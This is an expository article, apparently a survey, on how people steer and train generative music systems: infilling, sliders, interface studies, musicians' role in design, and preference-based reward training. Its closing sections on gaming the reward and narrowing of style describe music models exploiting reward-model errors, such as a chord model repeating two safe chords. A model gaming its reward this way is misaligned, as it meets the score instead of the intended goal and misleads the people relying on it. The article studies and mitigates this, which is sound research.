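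The effect of a composer's response to a draft depends on how the software uses it. If she only presses "generate again", a basic system draws a new candidate the same way as the last, and it may contain the fault she just rejected. Better software can keep the parts she liked, change a control, or adjust the model to her taste during the session. Some developers also collect many people's ratings and retrain the model for everyone, but this changes later versions of the system, not the song she is working on.

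### Regenerating only the marked part

Suppose a piece has four phrases of eight seconds each, and a songwriter finds about one generated phrase in four good enough to keep. If the system returns only whole pieces, and the phrases vary independently, about one piece in 256 will have four good phrases. She would listen for more than two hours, on average, before hearing one. If she can replace one phrase at a time, she needs about four attempts for each, or 16 phrases in all, which take a little over two minutes to hear. Real phrases have to fit together, so she would need longer than that, but she would still save a lot of time.

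Infilling makes this possible. The software divides the piece into a masked part, which the user wants to replace, and the context, which stays fixed. The model then samples new notes for the masked part:

new notes ~ p(masked part | context, controls)

The model draws notes at random, with probabilities that depend on the surrounding music and on any controls, such as a mood setting.

A model that generates from left to right is badly suited to this task, because it takes account only of the music before the gap. If it replaced bars 5 and 6, it could write a pleasant bar 6 that doesn't lead into bar 7. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compose with Me*, avoid this in their Collaborative Music Inpainter, a system for symbolic music, by changing the order of the sequence:

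1. The user marks the bars she dislikes, and the software replaces their notes with a marker.
2. The software puts the music from both sides of the gap first and leaves the missing notes until last.
3. One network reads the remaining music, and another predicts a summary of what the gap should contain, in the form of numbers rather than notes.
4. The generator writes the new notes one by one, using both the surrounding music and the summary.

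Hu and colleagues trained the system on about a million MIDI files, hiding between 10% and 80% of each sequence. In a survey of 41 listeners, its infilled passages scored 3.73 out of 5 for musicality, compared with 3.27 for the best competing model.

The system also learns from each mark. After a round, it adjusts the two networks that produce the summary, using this penalty:

penalty = max(0, N − P + 0.1)

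N is the similarity between the predicted summary of the marked bars and the bars the user rejected. P is the same similarity for a stretch she left unmarked. If N is 0.8 and P is 0.6, the penalty is 0.3. Training reduces it by lowering N and raising P, which moves the predictions for the marked bars away from what she rejected and keeps those for the unmarked stretch close to what she left alone. Training treats the unmarked stretch as music she didn't object to, though she may not have got to it yet.

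According to Hu and colleagues, this learning reduces the number of rounds by about 44%, but the users in that test were simulated. The program marked a passage at random and picked another at random as one the "user" liked. The satisfaction score rose as the regenerated passage became more similar to the liked one, as measured by the system's own network. For a songwriter who wanted a contrasting bridge, the score would fall as the passage got closer to what she wanted. Human listeners' ratings changed only slightly with the learning. Creativity rose from 3.34 to 3.59, while the score for how well the passage fitted its surroundings fell from 3.15 to 3.10. The researchers had not yet built an interface, so no musician had used the full cycle.

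A mark shows where a problem is but not how to fix it. In *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020) added controls to infilling in Cococo, an editor for two-bar pieces in four voices. When the user moves a slider, the software multiplies the model's probability for each note by a preference weight and rescales the results to sum to 1.

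Suppose the context gives E a probability of 0.6, E flat 0.3 and F 0.1. The user moves the slider towards "sad", which sets the weights for these notes at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03. E flat is now the most likely note, but E can still occur if the surrounding music strongly favours it. Because the method changes only the final probabilities, the model needs no retraining.

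### The time it takes to listen

Generation keeps getting faster, but a three-minute song still takes three minutes to hear. The listening time for a session is the number of rounds times the number of candidates per round times the length of each candidate. Ten rounds of four three-minute songs take two hours. An eight-bar passage in 4/4 at 120 beats a minute lasts only 16 seconds, so 40 candidates take 10 minutes and 40 seconds. If the composer hears each one with four bars of context on either side, the time doubles to about 21 minutes.

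Researchers faced this problem long before neural networks could write songs. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) describes interactive evolution as replacing a computed fitness score with human selection. The software starts with a population of phrases, a person chooses or rates them, and the software combines parts of the favourites, makes small random changes and presents a new generation. GenJam, a program that John Biles began developing in the 1990s, learned to improvise jazz solos this way. A human mentor listened to it play and signalled "good" or "bad" whenever a phrase prompted a reaction.

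Evolutionary algorithms work best with large populations and many generations, which is practical when a formula can score each candidate. With 100 phrases of eight seconds each, a thousand generations would take a person more than nine days of continuous listening. Someone choosing between pictures can see twenty at once, but melodies have to be heard one at a time. Biles called this the fitness bottleneck, and it severely limited GenJam's design. People also tire after relatively few generations, so they probably listen less carefully to later candidates.

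The survey *AI Methods in Algorithmic Composition* (2014) lists several ways to reduce the burden. Some researchers kept populations small or melodies short, and one recruited more listeners over the web. Another played short melodies as a continuous stream and let the listener respond with a single yes-or-no signal. Others displayed statistics or pictures of the music so people could judge it without hearing it. This saves time but changes what they are judging, because a picture can show that a melody leaps around but not whether the leaps are exciting.

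Biles also tried to train a neural network to do some of the mentor's rating, but that failed. *GenJam in Transition* (Biles, 2002) explains that by 2002 GenJam no longer used fitness ratings and had become an autonomous system that still performed live with people. This removed the rating bottleneck, but it also meant the mentor no longer helped decide which phrases survived.

Later systems are designed to learn more from each hearing. *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proposes inferring a listener's criteria from her rankings of pieces, which could help a system make better use of a few careful comparisons. But it acknowledges that methods that adapt to an individual during use need continued evaluation by that person.

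### Smaller decisions for novices

Short passages take less time to listen to and can make faults easier to find. Before building Cococo, Louie and colleagues watched 11 novice composers use an ordinary infilling interface. The novices could hear that something was wrong but often couldn't find the note responsible, because the system had filled in several voices at once. One had written a dark, suspenseful motif and got back harmonious music suited to an upscale restaurant. The interface gave the novice no way to ask for suspense.

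Cococo lets users choose which voices and bars to fill, compare several alternatives, and move sliders towards happier, sadder, more conventional or more surprising music. In the main study, 21 people who had played an instrument but had little or no experience of composing wrote one piece with Cococo and another with a plain interface that also offered infilling. They had 15 minutes for each piece, and the order of the interfaces varied. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control at 5.9 with Cococo and 3.5 with the plain interface. They rated ownership, the feeling that the piece was theirs, at 5.2 with Cococo and 3.8 with the plain interface. Ratings of effort and of how unique the pieces felt did not differ significantly.

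Many participants built the music one voice at a time and stopped to listen after each. This short decision cycle helped them correct the piece, because when something later sounded wrong, they had a better idea of which voice had caused it.

Some novices still hesitated to use the control they had. One generated three voices together because they assumed the AI would know how to combine them, and another feared that a local edit would spoil the rest. Others blamed their own opening notes when the output was poor. These are mild signs of automation bias, even though the interface was designed for people to intervene.

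The study can't show that the music was better, because only the participants judged it. It also can't separate the effect of the steering method from the effect of simply having more controls, as Louie and colleagues acknowledge. Even a slider with a weak effect might make someone feel more in control.

### A better model or a better interface

Louie, Engel and Huang (2021) added outside listeners in a later study, *Expressive Communication*. They asked 26 people, most of them not professional musicians, to compose short piano pieces that matched the image and words on a card. Listeners then heard pairs of pieces by the same person for the same card and judged which better evoked the card and which sounded more musical.

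In the interface comparison, everyone used the same model, Music Transformer. The "Radio" interface offered ten complete phrases of about 15 seconds, and the composer picked one. The "Steering" interface built the phrase in three five-second chunks, with ten options for the first chunk and five for each of the others, and let composers request changes such as slower, higher or more dissonant music. Listening to every option once takes 150 seconds with Radio and 100 seconds with Steering. The researchers had generated 100 openings, with 100 continuations at each later step, which makes a million possible phrases that would take nearly six months to hear.

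In the model comparison, composers used the Radio interface with Music Transformer and with PerformanceRNN, an older and less coherent model. The 20 listeners made 1,020 judgements across both comparisons. On a scale from −2 to 2, they preferred the Steering pieces by an average of 0.31 for evoking the card, and the Music Transformer pieces by 0.24. They also found the Steering and Music Transformer pieces more musical.

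The composers' own ratings changed much more with the interface than with the model. The table below also includes the earlier Cococo study.

| Change | Felt control, before and after | Ownership, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain infilling to Cococo | 3.5 to 5.9 | 3.8 to 5.2 |
| Radio to Steering interface | 2.58 to 5.0 | 2.42 to 4.8 |
| PerformanceRNN to Music Transformer | 2.32 to 2.64 | 2.28 to 2.84 |

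Steering roughly doubled the composers' sense of control, but listeners on average only slightly preferred the resulting music. The composers noticed no significant difference in how well their pieces expressed the card. A composer's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to how much the music has improved, although both rose in this case.

Steering helped with the cards for fear and conflict, which were rare in Music Transformer's random output, but not with those for sadness or curiosity, where picking from random phrases worked just as well. Choosing from a batch can only find what the model already tends to produce. That may be enough for a composer whose idea suits the model, but one with an unusual idea needs some way to steer the model towards it.

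Louie and colleagues never combined the Steering interface with the weaker model, so they can't say whether good steering would have compensated for it. The two models also had different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a better design. The 1,020 judgements cover just 51 pairs of short piano phrases. The study is still the best evidence here that choosing in smaller steps can change what an audience hears, because the other studies mostly measured how composing felt.

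### Seeing and editing the interpretation

All of these tools let people respond to music the system has already generated. A musician could instead correct the system's interpretation of her request. Hu, Chen and colleagues tested this with 180 musicians in *Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?* (2025), using three interfaces to the same language model, GPT-4o. One interface hid the model's interpretation, one displayed it, and one let people edit it. For example, the editable version might show that the model had taken "gentle" to mean a slow tempo and arpeggios in C major.

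The participants were 60 beginners, 60 people with intermediate experience and 60 with more than ten years of practice. Each participant used every interface for two weeks, in varying order, with a week's break between interfaces. They worked on three set tasks and a project of their own, then answered 15 questions on a seven-point scale. They rated the editable interface highest and the hidden one lowest for letting them dispute the model's interpretation, steer the process and protect unusual ideas.

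Interviews with six participants show why users needed to edit the system's interpretation as well as see it. One songwriter asked for a groove in 7/8 and kept getting 4/4. With the visible interface, he could read the step that "normalized" the rhythm but couldn't remove it. With the editable one, he deleted the step and the next version stayed in 7/8. In the terms of the 2019 guidelines, he could monitor that decision with the visible interface but was in the loop for it only with the editable one. Editing worked less well for a professional musician who told the system to keep the open fifths and sliding ornaments of Cantonese opera. The next version only partly followed the instruction.

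The ratings provide only limited evidence. Hu and colleagues present them as charts, without exact figures. Some of the questions also come close to describing the editable interface, such as whether users could challenge specific steps of the reasoning, so high scores on them mostly confirm that people noticed the feature. The editable version also warned users when the music was drifting back towards common patterns and offered alternatives, and the study can't separate the effect of these safeguards from the effect of editing. No outside listeners judged the music.

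### Effort and ownership

Musicians may value some of the effort that designers usually try to reduce. In *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation*, Krol, Llano and McCormack (2025) gave eight practising musicians a tool called Rhapsody Refiner for four weeks. The musician uploads her own phrase and chooses what to vary, such as pitch or loudness. The software hides random parts of the phrase, and a model predicts replacements. This is close to infilling, except that the musician doesn't mark the exact notes to change.

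The musicians rarely liked a whole variation. They found moments worth keeping, sometimes among a lot of chaotic material, and developed these themselves. They said they felt in control of the process, and several said this was because the tool could do nothing without their own idea. Opinions on who deserved credit for the finished piece varied more. One credited the software with 10% of the song, while another considered the piece entirely their own work with some support. One musician didn't want variations that were ready to use, because the song would then feel less like theirs.

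Krol and colleagues suggest that tools for musicians who care about ownership should require effort. Their study can't test this, since it had no comparison group and relied on journals, software logs and interviews. They recruited people through their lab's existing contacts, and nobody assessed the music. Musicians who agree to spend a month with an experimental tool may also be unusually willing to search through its failures.

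A larger experiment, Wenting He's *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (2026), supports part of the argument. It compared three levels of automation among 162 students, who had 20 minutes to make a 30-second piece. At the low level, the AI suggested chords or short continuations. At the high level, it generated the whole piece and allowed one small edit. Half of the students had at least six years of formal musical training, and half had two years or less.

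| Group and automation level | Effort | Ownership | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less trained, low | 4.70 | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| Less trained, high | 3.98 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| More trained, low | 4.96 | 5.23 | 5.18 |
| More trained, high | 3.28 | 3.82 | 3.45 |

The ratings are out of 7, and sense of agency means the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. All three measures fell as automation increased, and they fell furthest among the trained musicians. Wenting He argues that lower effort weakens ownership, which weakens the sense of agency. But the high-automation group also lost nearly all of its power to change the music, so the experiment can't separate the effect of doing less work from the effect of making fewer decisions.

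The Cococo study suggests that decisions matter more than effort to musicians' sense of ownership. Its participants felt more ownership with the steering tools but reported no significant difference in effort. A tool is therefore more likely to protect ownership by leaving musicians the decisions they care about than by being harder to use, and it can save them effort elsewhere.

### Anchoring on the first candidate

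A polished first candidate may influence a composer's later choices through what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency for the first information people receive to pull their judgements towards it. Suppose a songwriter imagines a sparse guitar accompaniment, but the first candidate has lush strings. She spends the next six rounds making the strings quieter and never asks for the guitar. She has been in the loop throughout, but the first candidate has narrowed the changes she considers.

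Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, argue that people should correct a system's assumptions before it produces anything. Their Proactive Co-Creator asks clarifying questions and displays a diagram of what the user requested and what the model has added. The user can edit the diagram or leave particular choices to the AI. A musical version might ask whether a "lonely" song should have one instrument or several.

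Wang and Pushkarna tried the system with eight people from their own institution, most of them in technical jobs. On a scale where 3 meant no change, participants rated their sense of agency at 4.09, ownership at 3.22 and authorship, meaning willingness to claim public credit, at 2.75. The study had no control group and did not measure anchoring, and participants made text, images and video, not music. The results show that some people liked making choices before generation, but they do not show that those choices kept people closer to their original ideas.

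A system's early questions can also influence people. One participant, who had chosen from the system's options at every step, was unsure afterwards whether the result was what they had originally wanted. A multiple-choice question about instruments may anchor a songwriter almost as strongly as a finished recording, especially if the options leave out the instrument they had in mind.

Something similar may happen in music. One beginner in the study of editable interpretations kept asking for a bright piece with unusual colours and kept getting piano in C major. He began to think this might be what "bright" meant, and stopped asking for other instruments. This is one person's recollection, and it involves repeated outputs rather than a single polished one, but it shows how a user can start adapting to the system while appearing to direct it.

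To test this properly, researchers could ask composers to write down their intentions, then give half of them a polished candidate and half a rough sketch. They could then compare the final pieces with both the starting material and the written intentions. Several composers using the Radio interface enjoyed being led in unexpected directions, so some influence would be welcome. It may suit a songwriter with no fixed idea, but it is riskier for one writing to a film director's brief.

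### Agents and feedback at different levels

The newest composition tools use AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks towards a goal) to manage more of the revision cycle. In YouAndOrchestra, an open-source project, specialised agents propose a composition and critic agents assess it. Salkever (2026) writes in *AI Music Needs More Knobs* that the user can give feedback on the whole piece, a section, or a particular bar, beat or instrument. *MIRA* (2026) uses an agent earlier in the process, to refine the user's request to a text-to-music system.

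Being able to switch between levels suits the way people revise music. "Make the last chorus more restrained" and "take out the snare on beat four of bar 60" are both useful instructions to an arranger, but broader changes take longer to check. After a change to the whole of a three-minute song, the user has to hear all three minutes again. A change to one bar at 120 beats a minute takes six seconds to check with a bar on either side, provided the software has kept everything else fixed. Infilling does this by design, but an agent that rewrites the score from a written instruction might also change something the user liked.

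Feedback at different levels can also conflict. If she approves a busy drum fill and later asks for a calmer chorus, the system has to decide whether to keep the fill. YouAndOrchestra records which agent proposed each note, which musical rule applied and what feedback changed it. She could use this record to see why a fill disappeared or why the chorus changed key, and reverse the decision.

The critic agents are meant to catch structural problems before the user listens to a bad version. That could greatly reduce listening time, but software then makes the first selection. If a critic rejects a chord progression for breaking a rule, the user may never hear it, even if breaking the rule made it interesting. She would be in the loop only for the candidates that passed, unless the interface also let her inspect the rejected ones.

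Salkever wrote the article to promote a conference talk by the project's creator, Yusuke Shibui, and it reports no tests with users. In *Workflow-Based Evaluation of Music Generation Systems*, Dadman, Bremdal and Bergsland (2025) had one evaluator try eight open-source systems in early 2024 and found that the systems struggled to keep themes and structure coherent. Those systems are now dated, but user tests of an agent tool should still check for coherence, because a piece can pass every check on its individual bars and still lose its theme halfway through.

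## Musicians' part in designing and training systems

A songwriter using a finished system can steer, mark or reject only what its developers allowed for. Others have already decided which recordings to train it on, whether it accepts a chord chart and what counts as a good song. Musicians who take part in these decisions carry out the design half of on-the-loop oversight, which de Berardinis and colleagues identify with the involvement of creative professionals.

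A company can say it "worked with musicians" whether or not they influenced the system. Suppose a producer testing a prototype complains that the drums always sound too clean. If the developers respond by adding rougher recordings to the training data, she has influenced a decision. If they note the complaint but leave the drums as they are, they have only consulted her. If they invited her only so that they could use her photograph on the launch page, her involvement was promotional.

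### Choosing what to build

The first decision in designing a system is what it is for. *MusGU+* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Serra and colleagues, 2026) quotes the chief executive of the song generator Suno as saying that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. A developer who believes this will try to shorten the process. The musicians who spent a month with Rhapsody Refiner might have set a different goal, since one of them didn't want ready-to-use variations.

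In *Redefining the User in Human-Generative AI Collaboration* (2024), Tron Gianet, Di Caro and Rapp observed that most studies looked at how people cope with existing AI tools, and few looked at how composers work. They planned to interview 18 musicians and watch composers for at least 60 hours. In the first interviews, composers said they chose whether to begin with melody, harmony or timbre according to what the piece was for and what they wanted to communicate. Many also already worked with bandmates, clients or sound engineers, so a tool designed for one person working alone may not suit how they work.

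Music therapists helped shape one generative tool before it was built. *Designing a Generative AI-Assisted Music Psychotherapy Tool for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (2026) describes an online workshop with four practising therapists early in the design process. Each therapist invented a client based on clinical experience, then drafted a course of therapy and example prompts for the tool to use. The therapists influenced the design by writing part of the specification, but the group was small, and they took part as clinicians, not as performers or composers.

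The best-documented case with songwriters is a contest for songs made with AI, which the Dutch broadcaster VPRO ran in early 2020. Huang, Koops and colleagues (2020), in *AI Song Contest*, surveyed all 13 teams, 61 people in total. Most teams mixed musicians with developers, and each could use any models it liked. Teams with professional musicians often limited the AI to generating lyrics and melodic lines, and left the arrangement to the musicians. Teams with more technical than musical expertise tended to use models that produced melody, harmony, bass and drums together.

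The available tools partly determined their choice. Every team generated its lyrics with AI, partly because the language model GPT-2 was available with a ready-made script for adapting it. Models existed for melodies and drum parts but not for motifs or choruses, so teams divided their songs into parts the models could generate. Huang and colleagues concluded that the tools' availability and limits were driving the creative process, and recommended that developers start from the workflows and building blocks musicians already use. This conclusion relies on the teams' own accounts, but the teams had little reason to exaggerate how much the software had limited them.

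### Selecting data and designing controls

Several contest teams changed a model's style by choosing new training data. One team fine-tuned GPT-2 on lyrics ranging from uplifting pop to German death metal. It also trained an audio model on unaccompanied singing, which produced something like babbling. A singer on the team wrote down the words she thought she heard, sang them back and spent a day developing them into the song's story.

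These musicians had power over the data because they were on the same small team as the developers. A composer who advises a large company has no such power unless the company gives it to her, but with some systems she can do the training herself. Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues found that RAVE, DDSP-VST and Neutone Morpho, which all transform or synthesise sound, can learn from a small personal collection on a modest computer. MusicGen and several other research models also allow retraining, but most musicians lack the hardware, data and skills for it. Suno and its competitor Udio offered no practical way to retrain their models.

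A musician can also redesign a system's controls without retraining its model. *Opening the Design Space* (2026) describes a researcher's two years of performing with five self-built AI instruments, made from synthesizers, music software and cheap hardware. The models were small and needed little data. The researcher found that changing the mapping, meaning which controls the model reads and which it operates, can replace retraining. For example, a model that has learned how a player moves one dial could operate the filter one night and the pitch the next, and the result would sound like a different instrument.

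One artist's practice shows how much a performer can change when nobody else has to approve the change, but it isn't evidence that other musicians would want these instruments. Users of most commercial systems can't change such mappings themselves and have to ask for changes.

### Testing prototypes

By the time musicians test a prototype, the developers have usually made the expensive decisions, but testers can still get a feature fixed or dropped. In *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training*, Singh, Aryasomayajula and colleagues (2025) built a system that took up to three songs from a user and generated a similar one. In the first round of testing, combinations of two or more songs often came out distorted and earned too few high ratings to be useful for training, so the researchers left combinations out of the final stage. The testers thus changed the study's scope, although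 the paper describes them only as selected users, not as musicians.

More often, musicians who test a system are only consulted about it. For *Music Generation using Human-In-The-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Justus (2025) had 13 people try a program that learned from their ratings. The three experts, who knew music theory and composed as a hobby, asked for richer chord progressions and better layering of percussion. Users also wanted more expressive dynamics and modes suited to particular genres. Justus recorded these requests as suggestions for later work.

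In developers' artist programmes, invited musicians use a tool before its release. They might influence its design, be consulted about it or help promote it. Their testimonials don't help to distinguish these roles, because a musician who depends on a company for a fee or early access has a reason to be polite. A developer could clarify the musicians' role by publishing what they asked for, which requests it refused and who had the final say.

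### Judging the result

Musicians can also judge whether a system is good enough. The AI Music Generation Challenge 2022, which de Berardinis and colleagues describe, asked for Irish reels. The organisers first rejected tunes that were plagiarised, had the wrong rhythm or used modes that reels don't normally use. Expert judges then rated the structure and melody of the remaining tunes and discussed which deserved a prize. The judges could keep a weak tune from winning, which is much less power than a vote on whether a company may release a model.

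Expertise matters here because musical training affects aesthetic judgements. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, and note that an inexperienced listener asked about "quality" may confuse a good recording with a good piece. They also distinguish evaluating a system's output from evaluating its use. A system that makes beautiful music may still be useless to a composer who can't get it to write the music she needs.

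Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues designed MusGU+ to evaluate use. It has 15 criteria in three groups:

- Adaptability: whether musicians can train the model on their own material.
- Usability: whether it runs in real time and fits into their usual software, among other things.
- Controllability: whether they can steer separate musical features over time.

A system scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion. On dataset size, for instance, it scores 1 if minutes or a few hours of audio are enough to adapt it, 0.5 if it needs tens of hours, and 0 if it needs hundreds. The researchers applied the criteria to ten audio systems. RAVE, DDSP-VST, Neutone Morpho and a research system called AFTER did best on usability and controllability. Suno and Udio came last on controllability, despite their simple interfaces and active user communities. Udio also didn't let users download what they had made.

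This is a useful correction to rankings based only on sound, but musicians had a limited part in it. The researchers, who also make music, wrote the criteria and consulted producers and sound designers informally. They based the scores on documentation, code and interfaces and did not run a formal user study, so a control with full marks might still be frustrating to use in a session.

### How ratings become training

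Only a few musicians can sit in a design meeting, but thousands of people can rate clips. The usual method has three steps:

1. The system generates two candidates for the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each candidate a score and predicts which one people would choose.
3. Developers adjust the music model so that it produces candidates with higher scores.

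The standard formula for the prediction, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two candidates. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the favourite. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same answer, because only the difference counts.

To fit the scores, the software computes a penalty for each rated pair, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it had given to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, in which case training moves the two scores closer together. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns which features of a recording raters tend to prefer.

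In reinforcement learning, the music model generates a clip, the reward model scores it, and training makes the choices that led to high-scoring clips more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate scoring step during training and raises the probability of each winning clip relative to the losing one. A developer can also leave the music model unchanged, generate 32 clips and deliver the one the reward model scores highest.

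### The majority's taste

A single score can't represent two groups with different tastes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a polished mix and 40% prefer a rough one. The formula then scores the polished mix about 0.41 higher. It would give the same difference if every rater were undecided and picked the polished mix six times out of ten, so nobody can tell from the scores that there are two groups. If the software then delivers whichever mix scores higher, everyone gets the polished one, including the 40% who prefer the rough one.

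Training can push the music model in the same direction. In reinforcement learning, developers typically maximise the average score minus w times the drift from the original model, where w is a weight they choose. If the original model made polished and rough mixes equally often, the ideal result of this training is a model that makes them with odds of:

exp(0.41/w) to 1 in favour of polish

With w at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' 60–40 split. With w at 0.1, they are about 58 to 1, and fewer than two songs in 100 get a rough mix. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and the difference comes from w, a technical setting that they never see.

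### MusicRL and its 300,000 choices

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first music generator trained on human preferences at a large scale. Google had put its text-to-music model, MusicLM, on a public website, where each prompt produced two 20-second clips and the user could award a trophy to one of them. The researchers deliberately gave no instructions about what to listen for. They counted only choices by people who had played both clips, which gave them 300,000 pairs.

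The reward model correctly predicted the user's choice for 60% of the 15,000 pairs set aside for testing, compared with 50% for guessing. Team members who judged 156 of the pairs also agreed with the users only 60% of the time. People's tastes in music differ, and some users may have awarded trophies carelessly.

The researchers trained three versions of the model and compared each with the original. They used 101 prompts, with three raters for each comparison.

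| Version | What training rewarded | Win rate against MusicLM, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | Match to the text and audio quality | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | Predicted user preference | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | Text match and audio quality, then predicted user preference | 87% |

MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-R in 66% of the comparisons that had a winner, so the users' choices did improve the music. But on their own, the 300,000 choices did no better than two automatic scores, one of which the researchers had trained on a much smaller set of audio-quality ratings.

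Users' choices did not depend mainly on how well a clip matched the prompt or on its audio quality. They preferred the clip that matched their text better only 51.6% of the time, and the one with better audio quality 53.3% of the time. When the reward model was given only three to five seconds of each clip, its accuracy fell to 56%, so part of what people liked probably took longer to develop. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a review of the field, takes this as evidence that current measures of music quality are inadequate.

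Removing the prompt hardly affected the reward model's accuracy either, which makes the majority problem worse. A songwriter can ask for a rough mix, but a reward model whose scores depend little on the request will still tend to rate polished mixes higher.

### Learning from a few people

Two experiments from 2025 used far fewer people. In Justus's program, each user trained a separate model. It began with random notes from a scale the user had chosen, along with random percussion. At each step it made one small change, such as raising a note or removing it, then played the result and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. The program kept a running value for each possible change in each situation:

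new value = old value + 0.1 × (rating + 0.9 × best next value − old value)

Suppose every value starts at 0. If the program raises a note and the user rates the result 8, the value of that change rises to 0.8. A second 8 for the same change in the same situation raises it to 1.52, if the best next value is still 0. Half the time the program picked the change with the highest value, and otherwise it picked one at random.

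Ratings rose during training, but Justus had no comparison group, so the testers may just have got used to the program. Justus acknowledges that the method also scales badly, because even a short melody has a huge number of possible versions. It also has the same listening bottleneck as GenJam.

Singh and colleagues instead pooled ratings from a group of users. Five users rated songs from a base model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-rated songs. Then 50 users rated songs from both versions without choosing which version they got. The researchers picked 100 of the new version's songs that users had rated above a comparable song from the training data, and trained a third version on them.

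The average rating rose from 2.75 for the base model (501 songs) to 2.95 for the second version (493) and 3.34 for the third (174). But for one of the ten input songs, the rating fell from 2.48 to 2.26 with the second version, then rose to 2.66 with the third. The same 50 people chose the training songs for the third version and then rated it, so the improvement may partly reflect their taste, and other listeners might hear a smaller one.

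### Who the raters are

*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of the raters. The paper fits an open reward model to 17,554 pairs from four public collections.

| Collection | Raters | Training pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Crowdworkers | 12,480 | 71% |
| SongEval | Professional musicians | 2,491 | 14% |
| MusicPrefs | Crowdworkers | 2,012 | 11% |
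| Music Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 571 | 3% |

About one in seven of the song pairs comes from professional musicians' ratings. The musicians rated songs one at a time on five aesthetic qualities, and Kim and colleagues then paired songs whose ratings clearly differed.

TuneJury chose the same clip as the human raters in 70.9% of 2,035 test pairs. Agreement was highest on the musicians' pairs, at 90.8%, but those were easy because the researchers had left out close calls. On the crowdworkers' AIME pairs it was 67.4%. Two of the researchers also judged 30 pairs from Music Arena without seeing the votes. One agreed with the public on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26. People with similar backgrounds may share a taste that the public doesn't, so the choice of raters may matter.

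Most of the raters in these collections have no say in what happens to their answers, so they are not on the loop. Cideron and colleagues point to another gap, between the ordinary users who supplied the preferences for MusicRL and the selected raters who judged the results. Those raters needed more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles, but they didn't have to play or write music.

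Software increasingly does the rating instead of people. *DiffRhythm+* (2025), a full-song generator, uses automatic aesthetic scores to pick its winning and losing songs. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) uses software to build 90,000 training comparisons for each of its datasets. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) uses TuneJury's scores, but in its preference-tuning step, software picks the winners only by how well they match the text. One earlier reward model learned from about 6,600 human comparisons and 110,000 labels from a language model. A model can therefore go through "preference training" and be shaped by people's taste only very indirectly, or not at all.

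*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human rater with an AI model that scores each clip's audio using a written scoresheet. The researchers generated six clips for each of 4,416 training prompts and paired the two best with the two worst. They set the weights of the scoresheet's seven parts by hand. Match to the prompt counts for 25% of the total, production quality for 15% and melody for 10%. A clip with 9 out of 10 for melody and 5 for production therefore scores lower than one with those two scores reversed, if the rest are equal. Many songwriters would object to that weighting, which would take a minute to change. A written scoresheet gives musicians an unusually direct way to influence training, if they are shown it.

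### Gaming the reward

A music model can raise its score without making better music by exploiting errors in the reward model. Cideron and colleagues encountered this problem when training MusicRL. Training on predicted user preference began to over-optimise in fewer than 2,000 steps, while the automatic scores for text and quality took about 10,000 steps to optimise. Too much training on user preference could also sharply reduce how well the music matched the prompt. The researchers therefore relied partly on human judgement to decide when to stop, listening to the results as well as checking the scores.

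Kim and colleagues measured the effect more closely. They had a small music model generate 900 clips, then trained it on the 90 that TuneJury scored highest. At the fastest learning rate, the average score rose from −0.26 to 0.15. For two clips that far apart, the preference formula predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one about 60% of the time. But the output's statistical distance from real music also grew, from 1.76 to 2.43. When they repeated the process at the slowest rate, the average score had fallen below its starting value by the third round.

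Training a model to raise its TuneJury scores can move it away from music that people would rate higher, partly because TuneJury has learned little about real recordings. In one test, human raters ranked real music first for musicality, ahead of four AI systems, while TuneJury ranked it third.

Using more than one measure helps. Wang and colleagues trained a small version of MusicGen on one of three automatic measures at a time. Each time, the chosen measure improved but at least one of the others got worse. Training on the scoresheet improved all three, though by less than the largest gain from a single measure. The AI listener was much weaker on exact requests. Training with it did not measurably improve the model's ability to get the key right, but training with a dedicated key detector did.

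### Narrowing of style

Rewards can also make the music monotonous. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that adds chords to a melody while a musician plays it. The reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody, and training on it led the model to repeat a few chords that fit almost anything. Training already included a penalty for playing one chord more than four times in a row, but a model can avoid that by alternating between two.

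To fix this, they added a second network that learns to distinguish the model's chord progressions from those in real songs. The model receives a bonus of −log(1 − D), where D is the second network's estimate of the probability that a progression is real. An obviously artificial progression with D at 0.1 receives about 0.1, and a convincing one with D at 0.9 receives about 2.3. The model no longer benefits from repeating two chords, because the second network soon learns to recognise the repetition.

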